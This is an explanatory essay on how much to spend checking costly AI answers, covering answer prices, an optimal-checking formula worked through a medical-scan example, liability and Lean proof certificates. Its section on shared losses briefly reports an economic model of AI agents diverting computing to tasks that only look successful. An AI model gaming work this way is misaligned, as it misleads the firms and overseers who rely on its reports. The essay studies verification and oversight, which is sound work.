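# How much to check an AI answer that cost thousands of dollars to produce

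## What an expensive answer is and what it means to check one

An AI system can use thousands of dollars of computing to produce a single answer, and in a few cases millions. The answer may be a mathematical proof, a molecule that might become a drug, or a design for a machine. It looks finished, but the person who ordered it must decide whether to rely on it. Checking means any work that helps determine whether the answer is right before anyone acts on it. This includes running a proof through a computer, having an expert read the answer, doing a laboratory test, or repeating the whole study.

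Suppose a company that stores medical scans has paid $6,000 for one AI answer, which consists of a compression routine for its files and a written argument that the routine never loses a pixel. If the argument is correct, the company will save money every month, but if it fails on some rare type of scan, the routine will damage records, perhaps without anyone noticing until a doctor opens one. The company could test the routine on old files over a weekend, hire a specialist to read the argument, do both, or switch the routine on tomorrow. The $6,000 is the only number the company knows for certain, and it isn't obvious that it should affect the choice.

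### How one answer comes to cost that much

Providers bill by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so an answer gets expensive when the model writes a lot of text to produce it. Much of that text is reasoning (the "chain of thought"), in which the model works through the problem before it answers, often at far greater length than the answer itself. A user can also run the same question many times in parallel and keep one result. If the answers are easy to compare, as numbers are, the user can keep the most common one, but with proofs someone has to choose. For some of its submissions to First Proof, a challenge that uses research-level mathematics, OpenAI had people choose the best of a few attempts.

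Agents add to the cost. An agent is a model that takes an action, such as running a program, reads the result and then picks its next action. Several agents can split a job. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes one test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which a group of agents doing AI research produced almost 13 million tokens.

The tools an AI uses also cost money. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful because the agents had expensive chips available the whole time, but a buyer who counts only tokens could still miss most of the cost.

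Test-time scaling means using more computing when a model answers a question. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models gained from longer reasoning only up to the lengths used in their training. Tillman believes that within the past year laboratories began to get past this limit, perhaps only in some fields, so that a model keeps improving with amounts of computing beyond those used in training. If that is right, spending a lot of money on an answer makes sense more often than it used to. Demand is rising among OpenAI's researchers. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds the growth rate in the title by valuing their agent use at list prices.

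Most answers are still cheap. On long AI-research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found mean prices from $3.90 to $89.90 depending on the model, and the model at $89.90 scored only slightly better than one at $16.50. Any definition of "expensive" also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's costly runs of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, made spending per answer a public topic in late 2024. By July 2026, *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) described systems that attempted such puzzles for $0.25 to $0.62 each. A 2024 system from a developer other than OpenAI had cost about $29 a puzzle and solved a little over half.

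### Answer price and cost per success

The answer price is the computing cost of producing one answer at list prices, including any attempts the system discards along the way. Cost per success is total spending, including spending on unusable answers, divided by the number of usable answers. If the scan company had bought three $6,000 routines that didn't run before getting a usable fourth at the same price, the answer price of the fourth would still be $6,000, but the cost per success would be $24,000.

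The model that succeeds most often may not have the lowest cost per success. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) ran AI agents on 75 realistic healthcare tasks. Sonnet-5.5 succeeded on 38 of them for $136, or $3.58 per success, and Opus-5.5 succeeded on 43 for $354, or $8.23 per success. The five extra successes cost about $44 each, which is worth paying only if a success is worth at least that much to the buyer. These totals leave out the cost of judging which answers were right, which a buyer would also have to pay.

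The cost of a usable answer depends on what counts as "usable". *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested eighteen models on 507 business tasks, running each model twenty times on every task. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest cost per success, at about 13 cents. Counting only tasks that a model got right all twenty times, GPT-5.4 was cheapest, at $6.80 per task, and GPT-5.6-sol fell to third.

OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 shows how far apart the two measures can be. The company published papers on 372 open problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, also from OpenAI, says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put this at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, which gives an answer price of $100 to $1,000. But the model had tried about 4,000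 problems, so it got one result for every eleven or so attempts. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with failures included, and the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

That assumption could be wrong in either direction. A model may stop early on a hopeless problem, or it may run to its limit on the problems where it finds nothing. The count of successes is also uncertain. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, and counting only those raises the multiple from eleven to seventeen. At least one result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, came from outside the standard procedure, and they take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours.

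Neither measure includes anyone's time. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) added up the costs of using agents for engineering work on a small local machine, and labour was the largest and electricity the smallest. The checks cost more than the answers in that case, because people had to write and calibrate an independent checking script for each new type of task before they could compare any results.

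### Whether agents are getting more expensive

A buyer planning ahead would want to know whether these prices are rising or falling, but this is disputed. The dispute starts from a measure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, then fits a curve for each model that relates this time to the model's chance of success. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. These horizons have grown exponentially for years.

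In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Toby Ord examined what that growth costs. He divided the cost of a task at a model's horizon by the length of the horizon to get a price per hour of human work replaced. At their most economical, models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near their limits they cost much more. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and probably too high.

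A critic replied in 2026 that the method inflates the rate. Ord took the costs from a chart that plots a model's horizon against the most it may spend on any one task. That cap has to cover the longest and most expensive tasks the model completes, because they help raise its horizon, but Ord divided the cap by the horizon, which is much shorter than those tasks. Using METR's records of individual runs, the critic found that GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method gives a budget of more than $10. Measured this way, leading models cost around 3% of what a person would at their 50% horizon, and the share has not risen from one model to the next. The figure covers only successful runs, which may be cheaper than failed ones. Including failures raised it for some older reasoning models and changed it little for most others.

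Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why the cost of using AI models can rise. Models may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if humans did them, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same job. Only the second would eventually make models too expensive to compete with human workers. The post suggests that most of the progress in 2025 was probably of the first kind, though its charts use invented data to illustrate the distinction.

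The critic has the better evidence on the narrow question, because it comes from what runs cost. Ord's observation about models near their limits has held up better. In the 2026 training-speed experiment, METR looked for the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. People needed very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. Agents did better than that on small budgets and worse on large ones, with the crossover somewhere between $0 and $3,000 depending on the model. Retesting showed that the apparent gains of two models, GPT-5 and Opus-4.1, were noise, so a large budget bought no improvement in those runs. The experiment covered only one task, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that it left out newer models that already existed in July, such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

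The price of any fixed level of performance is falling fast, but expensive answers persist because people keep paying for harder ones. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures a fall of about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall a year, and adds that much of the progress on benchmarks had come only from using more costly models.

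### What a check can get wrong

A check can fail by accepting a wrong answer (a false pass) or by rejecting a right one (a false alarm). How much either matters depends on the base rate, the share of answers of that kind that are right before any check. Suppose the scan company could order 100 routines like the one it bought, and 70 would be right. Suppose also that its check finds the fault in 80% of the faulty routines, which is its detection rate, and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones.

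| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 (false alarms) | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 6 (false passes) | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The company would accept 69 routines, 6 of them wrong. The residual risk, the probability that an accepted answer is still wrong, is 6 in 69, or about 9%, down from 30% before the check.

The same check gives different results when the base rate changes. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of 690 routine office tasks correctly. At that base rate, the check leaves a residual risk of about 0.5%, and roughly five out of six answers it rejects are correct. At a base rate of 10%, the check accepts 9 right answers and 18 wrong ones out of every 100, so two-thirds of what passes is wrong. OpenAI's model has a success rate close to 10% on open problems, and a buyer would face those odds if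 every failed attempt looked like a proof. A detection rate of 80% therefore means little without an estimate of the base rate.

### What should set the amount of checking

The simplest rule, spending a fixed share of an answer's computing price on checking it, would shrink the checking budget as computing got cheaper. At Roodman's rate of decline, the $6,000 routine would cost about $460 a year later. If the share were, say, a tenth, the company would then spend $46 on checking instead of $600, though a damaged scan would do just as much harm. The rule is easy to apply and makes some sense, because a longer chain of work has more places for a mistake.

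Perhaps the amount of checking should grow with the amount of computing, but more slowly. Much of a large bill may pay for attempts that nobody will use, and a proof found on the thousandth try can be as short as one found on the first. The reader has to read only the proof that was kept. But wide searches also introduce errors of their own, so the discarded attempts still matter somewhat.

The measure could instead be the money lost or harm done by acting on a wrong answer. The office tasks in *WorkBench Revisited* cost about 36 cents each with Claude Fable 5, and in 1.9% of them the model did something harmful, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Depending on the email, that mistake could be anything from a nuisance to a disaster.

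More generally, researchers who work on human oversight of AI want people to stay able to judge, and if necessary refuse, the work of systems that put in more effort than any person could repeat. Just reading the 13 million tokens from the AI Security Institute's test at 250 words a minute would take about 650 hours, or four months of full-time work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model a cost of automation that keeps falling with the price of computing, while human time limits how far the cost of verification can fall. At some point it pays a firm to use work that it hasn't verified, even when others bear part of the risk. Catalini, Hui and Wu assume that limit rather than measuring it, and the assumption is weakest where a machine can do the verifying. Where people have to judge the work themselves, they need some way to examine it without reading all of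 it. Pilditch and colleagues built software that sorts a long transcript into labelled phases and links each label back to the original text. When applied to the 13-million-token run, it showed agents busy with operational chores and writing up a manuscript, with little sign of sustained effort on coming up with hypotheses.

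## Setting the budget for checking

The scan company can work out how many days of checking its possible loss justifies once it has estimated four quantities. The first is p, the probability, before the check starts, that the routine is wrong. Suppose the routine has run on old files for a weekend without a problem, which lowers the company's estimate of p from 30% to 20%. The second is the loss, L, which the company estimates at $2 million for ruined records and the resulting claims. The third is c, the cost of a day of checking, which is $1,000 including the specialist's fee and the savings lost by waiting. The fourth is k, how fast the specialist finds faults.

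### From a loss to a number of days

Assume that each day of checking finds the same share of the faults that remain. If the routine has a fault, the probability that the specialist still hasn't found it after v days is e^(−kv). With k = 0.5, the specialist has a 39% chance of finding the fault on any day that begins with it still hidden, and needs two days on average. Assume also that the company can repair a fault cheaply once it knows about it. The expected cost of v days of checking is then

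p · L · e^(−kv) + c · v

The part before the plus sign is the expected loss from a fault that escapes, and the rest is the bill for checking. Each day reduces the expected loss by less than the day before did, while the bill keeps rising by $1,000. The total is lowest when a little more checking would save exactly what it costs, which happens when k·p·L·e^(−kv) = c. Solving for v gives the best number of days:

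v* = (1/k) · ln(k·p·L / c)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula applies only when k·p·L is greater than c. Otherwise even the first hour of checking costs more than it saves, so the best number of days is zero.

For the scan company, k·p·L is $200,000, or 200 times c. The logarithm of 200 is about 5.3, so the company should check for about 10.6 days. That costs $10,600 and cuts the probability that the routine is wrong from 20% to 0.1%. The expected loss that remains is $2,000, which brings the total to $12,600. Without any check the company would expect to lose $400,000. Looking at single days shows why it should stop there:

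| Day of checking | Expected loss removed | Cost of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $157,000 | $1,000 |
| 5 | $21,300 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $1,750 | $1,000 |
| 11 | $1,060 | $1,000 |
| 12 | $640 | $1,000 |

The budget grows slowly with the possible loss because it depends on the loss's logarithm. If the loss were $20 million, the company should add 4.6 days of checking, and if it were $200 million, another 4.6. A tenfold fall in p reduces the budget by 4.6 days.

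*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives the same formula for office workers who check AI drafts, and shows that with the best amount of checking, the residual risk is c/(k·L), which doesn't depend on p. If the company switched to an AI system that was wrong 2% of the time instead of 20%, it would check for 6 days instead of 10.6, and the routines it accepted would be exactly as risky as before. A better system makes the accepted work safer only once p is so low that checking is no longer worthwhile.

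Lijo also works out what a wrong estimate costs. Suppose the scan company believes the loss is $200,000 when it is really $2 million. It stops checking after 6 days, and the mistake costs it about $13,400 in expectation. If it instead believes the loss is $20 million, it wastes some days of checking, at a net cost of about $2,800. A company that is unsure of its loss should therefore lean towards the higher figure.

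The company can decide day by day whether to keep checking. After each day in which the specialist finds no fault, the company can lower its estimate of the probability that one exists, and stop when that probability times k·L no longer exceeds c. In this example, it stops when the probability falls to 0.1%, after about 11 days.

### Faults that the check can't find

The weakest assumption so far is that every fault would turn up eventually. Suppose instead that this kind of review can't detect 30% of the possible faults. For example, the specialist reads the written argument, but the fault is in how the hospital's scanners label their files, a detail that isn't in the argument. The best number of days falls only slightly, from 10.6 to 9.9, because the review can find fewer faults. But the residual risk rises from 0.1% to about 6%, which is an expected loss of $120,000.

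The company can't tell these two situations apart, because in both the specialist reads for ten days and finds nothing in the last few. Another day of the same review would remove about $800 of expected loss. A different check, such as a trial on files from every type of scanner, would remove about $47,000 on its first day if it found the remaining faults at the same speed. Even a much less effective check would be worth running, since at $1,000 a day it would pay for its first day if it found one in 120 of the faults that the reviewer can't see.

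After the first few days, the company should ask which faults its review couldn't have found, and look for a check that finds those. A second reviewer with the same training may add little. Catalini and colleagues similarly warn about using one AI system to audit another, because both can miss the same faults, and a high pass rate then creates false confidence.

Software engineers have used the formula for decades to decide when to stop testing, and have argued about its form for just as long. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) sets out the version that Goel and Okumoto published around 1980. That version replaces p with the expected number of faults in a program, so it also covers answers with many faults. It replaces L with the extra cost of fixing a fault after release instead of during testing.

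Two other curves drop the assumption of a constant share. Ohba argued that faults depend on one another, so testers find few at first, then many, then few again. On that curve, finding few faults on the first day is a poor reason to stop. Musa and Okumoto proposed a curve on which discoveries never stop and, in the long run, decline more slowly than they would with a constant share. With their curve, the same cost calculation makes the best testing time grow in proportion to the loss rather than to its logarithm. The figure of only 4.6 days for a tenfold loss therefore depends on discoveries declining as fast as a constant share implies.

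Lijo tested the curve on an AI reviewer, Sonnet-5.5, which checked short financial briefs that each contained a planted error. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup in the source documents, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which covered every line. A curve with a constant share fitted these results slightly better than a straight line. However, the test had only 25 briefs at each level, and a reviewer can check all nine figures in a brief, while a long mathematical argument has no similar list to complete.

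### Where the answer price enters

The formula leaves out the $6,000 that the company paid, because that money is spent whether or not the company checks. Wanting to protect a large investment motivates people to check, but it doesn't justify checking. If the routine had cost $600,000, with the same p, L, c and k, the company should still check for 10.6 days.

The price does matter when a check raises a false alarm, because the company then throws away a good answer and must buy another. Suppose each day of review carries a 1% risk of rejecting a sound routine. If a usable replacement costs $24,000, failed attempts included, this risk adds about $190 to the real cost of each day, and the best number of days falls only from 10.6 to 10.2. If a replacement costs $1 million, the risk adds $8,000 a day, and the best number falls to 6.2. False alarms are therefore a reason to spend fewer days checking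 a more expensive answer. But rechecking every alarm before discarding the answer is better, since a few thousand dollars more is little compared with $1 million.

A true alarm can be expensive too, so both Lijo and the software engineers subtract the cost of repair from the loss that finding the fault prevents. If the only way to repair a million-dollar answer is to buy a new one, finding the fault saves the company $1 million instead of $2 million, and the best number of days falls by 1.4.

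The price may also help in estimating the other quantities. People tend to spend more on questions where more is at stake, so a large bill often goes with a large L, though someone who can estimate L directly doesn't need the bill for this. The bill is a weak guide to p. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI models played employees who supervised a coding agent. When the employee kept asking for more work, the agent used about 21,100 tokens per task and got 48.8% of tasks right. When the employee aimed for a correct result at the lowest cost, the agent used 9,400 tokens and got 48.2% right. On the hard tasks, however, the agent got 39.8% right with the heavier spending and 25.0% with the lighter. A buyer who sees only the bill can't tell whether the money went on overcoming a difficulty, on repetition, or on a wide search over candidates, which changes p in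 its own way.

The most important link may be between the answer's cost and k. An expensive answer is often long, and the system may already have removed the obvious mistakes, so the rest are harder to find. If k is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the scan company should check for 37 days. As mistakes get even harder to find, the number of days rises to a peak of about 147 and then falls, reaching zero when a day of checking finds too little to be worth paying for.

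At that peak the company would spend $147,000, or 37% of the $400,000 it expects to lose without a check. The same ceiling applies beyond this example. If x stands for k·p·L/c, the best budget is p·L·(ln x)/x, and (ln x)/x is never greater than 1/e, which is about 0.37. So as long as the constant share roughly holds, a buyer who doesn't know how fast a reviewer finds faults can still cap the budget for a single kind of check at 37% of p·L.

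### Three rules compared

A company could spend a fixed percentage of the answer's price on checking, check every answer for a fixed time, or use the formula. The table compares the three methods for the scan company, using 10% of the price and ten days. Each cell gives the days of checking and then the total expected cost, which is the cost of checking plus the expected loss that remains afterward.

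| Situation | A tenth of the price | Ten days | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 routine, $2 million loss | 0.6 days, $297,000 | 10 days, $12,700 | 10.6 days, $12,600 |
| Same, but the routine cost $100,000 | 10 days, $12,700 | 10 days, $12,700 | 10.6 days, $12,600 |
| $6,000 routine, $200 million loss | 0.6 days, $29.6 million | 10 days, $280,000 | 19.8 days, $21,800 |
| $6,000 routine, $5,000 loss | 0.6 days, $1,300 | 10 days, $10,000 | 0 days, $1,000 |
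| $6,000 routine, $2 million loss, subtler faults (k = 0.1) | 0.6 days, $377,000 | 10 days, $157,000 | 36.9 days, $46,900 |

The percentage works well only where the price happens to be in the right proportion to everything else, as with the $100,000 routine. It works tolerably for a firm that buys many similar answers and resets the percentage whenever computing prices fall. It also makes some sense when a higher price means a longer answer. It has no support as a general rule. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of how much AI systems can discover, considers a system that generates many candidates and verifies only some of them. It concludes that no single split between generating and verifying is always best, because the best split depends on how quickly the candidates get worse down the ranking.

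A fixed checking time works fairly well over a wide range of losses. The best time grows only with the logarithm of the loss, so checking for ten days keeps the cost within about twice the minimum for any loss between $200,000 and $20 million. A department whose answers are alike in length and subject could therefore choose one checking time and keep it. A fixed time wastes money on trivial answers and works badly for long ones.

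*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) shows how poorly checking a fixed number of claims can work on long documents. Suppose half of all documents are clean and the other half contain two false claims each. To be 80% sure that a document is clean when the checks find no errors, a checker has to examine 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. Examining only 5 of the 80 would make the checker about 53% sure, up from 50% before checking.

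The formula does best in every row because the table uses the correct inputs. If the company assumes k = 0.5 when the faults are subtler and k is really 0.1, it stops after 10.6 days and its total is about $149,000, nearly as bad as with the fixed ten days. Buyers with no evidence about k could use a fixed time for ordinary answers and save the formula for those where p·L is large enough to justify measuring how well their reviewers find faults.

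### Thresholds, length and the price of expertise

The formula assumes that the company will use the answer after checking it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can use the AI's output, with or without a check, or instead do the task by hand. One of its detection curves has the same exponential form as the formula.

Their condition for starting to check is also close to k·p·L > c, except that L becomes the net gain from catching an error, after accounting for the work of redoing the task and the chance of failing at it. As a worker moves from using AI without checking to using it with checking, the amount of checking grows gradually from zero. But when a worker is on the border between working by hand and using AI, a small improvement in their skill at checking can suddenly make a large amount of checking worthwhile.

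For a buyer, ignoring the answer is the equivalent of working by hand. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) gives thresholds for a check that has a fixed cost and is always correct. Checking is better than ignoring the answer if the probability that it is right is at least the cost of the check divided by the answer's value. Checking is better than trusting the answer if the probability that it is wrong is at least the cost of the check divided by the damage from trusting a wrong answer.

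Suppose a correct routine is worth $300,000 to the scan company and a conclusive check costs $10,600. The company should ignore a routine with less than a 3.5% chance of being right, trust one with less than a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and check any routine in between. If the check cost more than about $261,000, checking would never be the best choice.

Lijo's experiment suggests that an AI reviewer changes how much it checks more abruptly than the formula recommends. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs had an error. The reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of its reviews, and switched between the two near that threshold. In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs were wrong but the reviewer was told 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews,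 and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when the reviewer was told the true rate. The experiment tested a single model that was following time values in its instructions, but it shows how much damage an overconfident estimate of p can do.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as many small decisions, of which a person has to inspect at least some fixed fraction. Human effort therefore grows in proportion to the size of the task, which seems to conflict with logarithmic growth. More capable agents reduce the effort per decision, but the growth remains proportional. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the simulations that reproduce it add little evidence.

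The two results are compatible because Liang varies the size of the task, while the 4.6 days come from varying the loss. In the formula, a longer answer mainly lowers k, because a day of reading covers a smaller part of it. If the scan company's written argument were twice as long and k fell to 0.25, the best number of days would rise from 10.6 to 18.4. If the argument were ten times as long, it would be about 60. The number of days grows somewhat more slowly than the length of the argument, because at some point more reading stops being worth its cost. Liang adds that automatic tests or formal proofs could stop the checking effort from growing with the task, but the total effort would still grow because people would have to specify what they want from each new decision. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if agents learn to handle new decisions while they work on a task.

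Catalini and colleagues also consider who should do the checking. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, divided by the checker's experience. Experts need less time but charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, verification gets quicker but more expensive.

The formula expresses the same trade-off as the ratio c/k, the cost of a day divided by the speed of discovery. The scan company's specialist has a ratio of $2,000. An expert who finds faults twice as fast but charges three times as much has a ratio of $3,000, which would raise the total expected cost from $12,600 to about $17,700. The expert is still worth hiring if the specialist cannot see some of the faults.

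The delay before a fault shows is harder to shorten by spending money. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while an investment can take years to fail. If nothing the company can do in two weeks would reveal the fault, k is close to zero and the formula gives a budget of zero, even though the routine may be unsafe. The company might do better to change L, for example by keeping the original scans for a year so that it can undo the damage.

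### When other people bear the loss

So far L has been the whole loss, but the scan company would pay only part of it. When a doctor opens a damaged scan, the patient and the hospital are also worse off. Suppose the company would lose $200,000 of the $2 million. It would then minimize its own costs by checking for 6 days instead of 10.6, which saves $4,600 on checking. The probability that the routine is wrong would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the expected loss to everyone else from $1,800 to $18,000. If the company's share were below $10,000, it would have no financial reason to check at all. The routine would go into use with a 20% chance of being wrong, and the expected loss to everyone else would be nearly $400,000.

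The same gap can exist within an organisation, between an employee who checks the answer and an employer who bears the consequences of mistakes. Huang and colleagues show that an employee who weighs effort and reward correctly may still check less than is best for the employer. They also show that a more capable AI system can make this worse by tempting people who are poor at checking to rely on it.

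Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with records of a radiologist who read 38 cases both with and without AI. With AI, the radiologist took about a third less time and was fully right in 39.5% of cases, compared with 44.7% without it. This fits the model, but the difference in accuracy is only two cases, and they don't offer it as a test of their theory.

Losses that fall on the whole economy are a further problem because no single firm can do much about them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models firms whose AI agents may divert computing power from useful work to tasks that only look successful. The more computing power agents divert across all firms, the more likely an economy-wide loss becomes. Each firm's own agents barely change that probability, so the firm leaves it out when deciding how much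 AI capacity to buy.

Pinter finds that firms don't necessarily buy too little checking. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, firms compete harder for employees and wages rise, so each firm earns less from its verification than it expected to. A small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off if there were no common risk, but with common risk it could leave them better or worse off. In the model, moving some money from AI capacity to verification reliably helps.

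Verification in Pinter's model also discourages agents from cheating, which is different from testing a finished answer. His model is therefore good evidence that firms ignore shared risks, but weaker evidence about how long a particular buyer should check. The simpler case, where the scan company's mistake hurts people who have no say in its budget, doesn't depend on wages in this way.

Liability closes the gap by making the buyer pay for harm to others. Xu and colleagues prove that a person who minimises expected costs will choose the socially best amount of checking if the fine for a defect, multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, equals the damage to others. For the scan company that damage is $1.8 million, so if victims can trace a ruined scan to the routine only 30% of the time, the fine has to be $6 million.

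The proof assumes that somebody can collect the fine in full, which often isn't possible. If the scan company has only $1 million to lose, its expected payment is $300,000. That payment and its own $200,000 loss together justify 7.8 days of checking, which leaves a residual risk of 0.4%. This is lower than the 1% without liability, but four times the risk at the full budget.

Insurance can make up some of the difference, because an insurer that would have to pay the full claim has a reason to ask for more checks or charge more if they aren't done. Catalini and colleagues list insurance premiums, warranties and strict liability (under which a firm pays even if it was not careless) among the measures that raise how much a firm will spend on verification. A warranty from the AI provider would shift the incentive to check to the provider, which may know more than the buyer about how often its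 answers fail.

None of this works well if the harm appears years later or nobody can trace it. An organisation can then reward the checking itself, and in Huang and colleagues' model such rewards lead more employees to check the AI's output. But an organisation that rewards visible effort pays for days of reading whether or not the reading could find anything. A reviewer on a daily rate would have little reason to tell the scan company that, after day ten, its money would be better spent on a different check.

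## Finding out how an answer can be checked

Before the scan company pays a specialist by the day, it should find out whether its answer can be checked faster than by reading it. The budget formula treats k, the speed at which a check finds faults, as given, but k depends mostly on the kind of check. A buyer can often choose the kind, and can sometimes change the question to make a better kind possible.

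### Sorting an answer by its cheapest decisive check

A check is decisive if its result would settle whether to act on the answer. To find the cheapest decisive check, the buyer first writes down the exact claim it would rely on. If the answer contains several claims, each needs sorting separately. The buyer then works down this table and stops at the first check that is both possible and decisive.

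| Check | When it is decisive | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A program verifies a certificate | The claim fits into a formal language and the producer can supply a proof in it | Whether the formal claim is the one the buyer meant |
| The buyer runs a test | The test covers every case the buyer will rely on | Cases outside the test |
| An expert reads the answer | The whole argument is on the page and the expert can follow it | Mistakes the expert misses, and facts that aren't on the page |
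| Someone runs an experiment in the world | The claim is about how people, materials or markets behave | Rare or late effects, and conditions unlike the experiment |

The rows run roughly from cheapest to most expensive for the buyer, though a simple test can cost less than a certificate. A cheap check that can't confirm an answer may still be worth running first if it could reject it. For example, laboratory tests can rule out a drug candidate, but only trials in people can show that it works.

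The scan company claims that its routine never loses a pixel on any scan. A weekend of tests on old files can't settle that, because next month's scans will be different. Instead of relying on an expert, the company could compress each new scan, decompress it, compare the result with the original, and delete the original only if the two match. This takes a little extra computing, but the company would no longer need to know whether the routine works on every possible scan. It still wouldn't know whether a hospital's machines will be able to open the files in ten years, but that is a much smaller question than the one the specialist was going to spend ten days on.

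### When checking is easier than producing

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five conditions that make an answer easy to check: everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the answer, and answers are easy to rank from better to worse.

Wei wrote the list to predict which tasks AI will learn to do well, since training needs many checked attempts. A buyer with a single answer can wait a week for a result and has nothing to rank, so the conditions that matter most to them are agreement on what counts as right and a check that tracks it closely. Wei's example of a problem that meets all five conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check, but it misses the fifth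 condition because its solutions are either right or wrong and can't be ranked. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, while a new diet that takes a minute to invent takes years to check. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, as when a programmer writes thorough tests before anyone submits code.

Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing it. The standard counterexample, from computer science, is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Similarly, multiplying two large primes takes a moment, but someone who sees only the product may need an enormous amount of computing to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

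People who think that checking is usually easier reply that, in these examples, the checker has to accept whatever answer turns up. In practice, if it isn't obvious that a program will stop, the buyer can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Someone selling the product of two primes can supply the primes too, and the buyer can multiply them. The primes are then a certificate, which is material supplied with an answer to make it easier to check.

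The two sides nearly agree that the hard cases are those where someone is trying to fool the checker or where the claim covers all inputs. An attacker can hide a flaw in one place, so the checker has to look everywhere. They still disagree about whether a person who has found a flaw can always convince the checker that it is there. Optimists say yes, because they know of hardly any examples where this failed. Sceptics answer that nobody would notice such examples, so their absence is weak evidence. Sceptics also object that confirming and repairing flaws one at a time doesn't show that none are left, which is the more useful point for a buyer.

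HAWK, a digital signature scheme, illustrates both cases. It was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years without breaking it. Then one researcher working with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They could check the attack quickly because it is a definite procedure and they knew the scheme well. They also had the most to gain from finding a mistake in it, so their quick agreement is strong evidence that the attack works. If the same $100,000 had bought a report that HAWK was safe,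 nobody could have confirmed it in a day, because that is a claim about every possible attack.

### What Lean checks

Mathematics has the best certificates for expensive answers. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and since 2000 there has been a $1 million prize for settling whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved that it can, using about 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the list price of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the 130 billion would cost about $6.5 million. The model that did the work has no list price, but executives also spoke of "millions of dollars",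 according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Reading everything the agents wrote would take one person more than six million hours. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that even the finished proof is mostly incomprehensible as written. They still have little doubt that it is correct, because GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours turning it into a Lean proof and verifying it.

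Lean is a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code. The author has to write out every definition and every step. A relatively small program called the kernel then accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules of logic from a few standard axioms and what the kernel has already accepted. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library that now has nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The kernel applies the same check regardless of who wrote the proof, how much it cost or how many attempts failed first.

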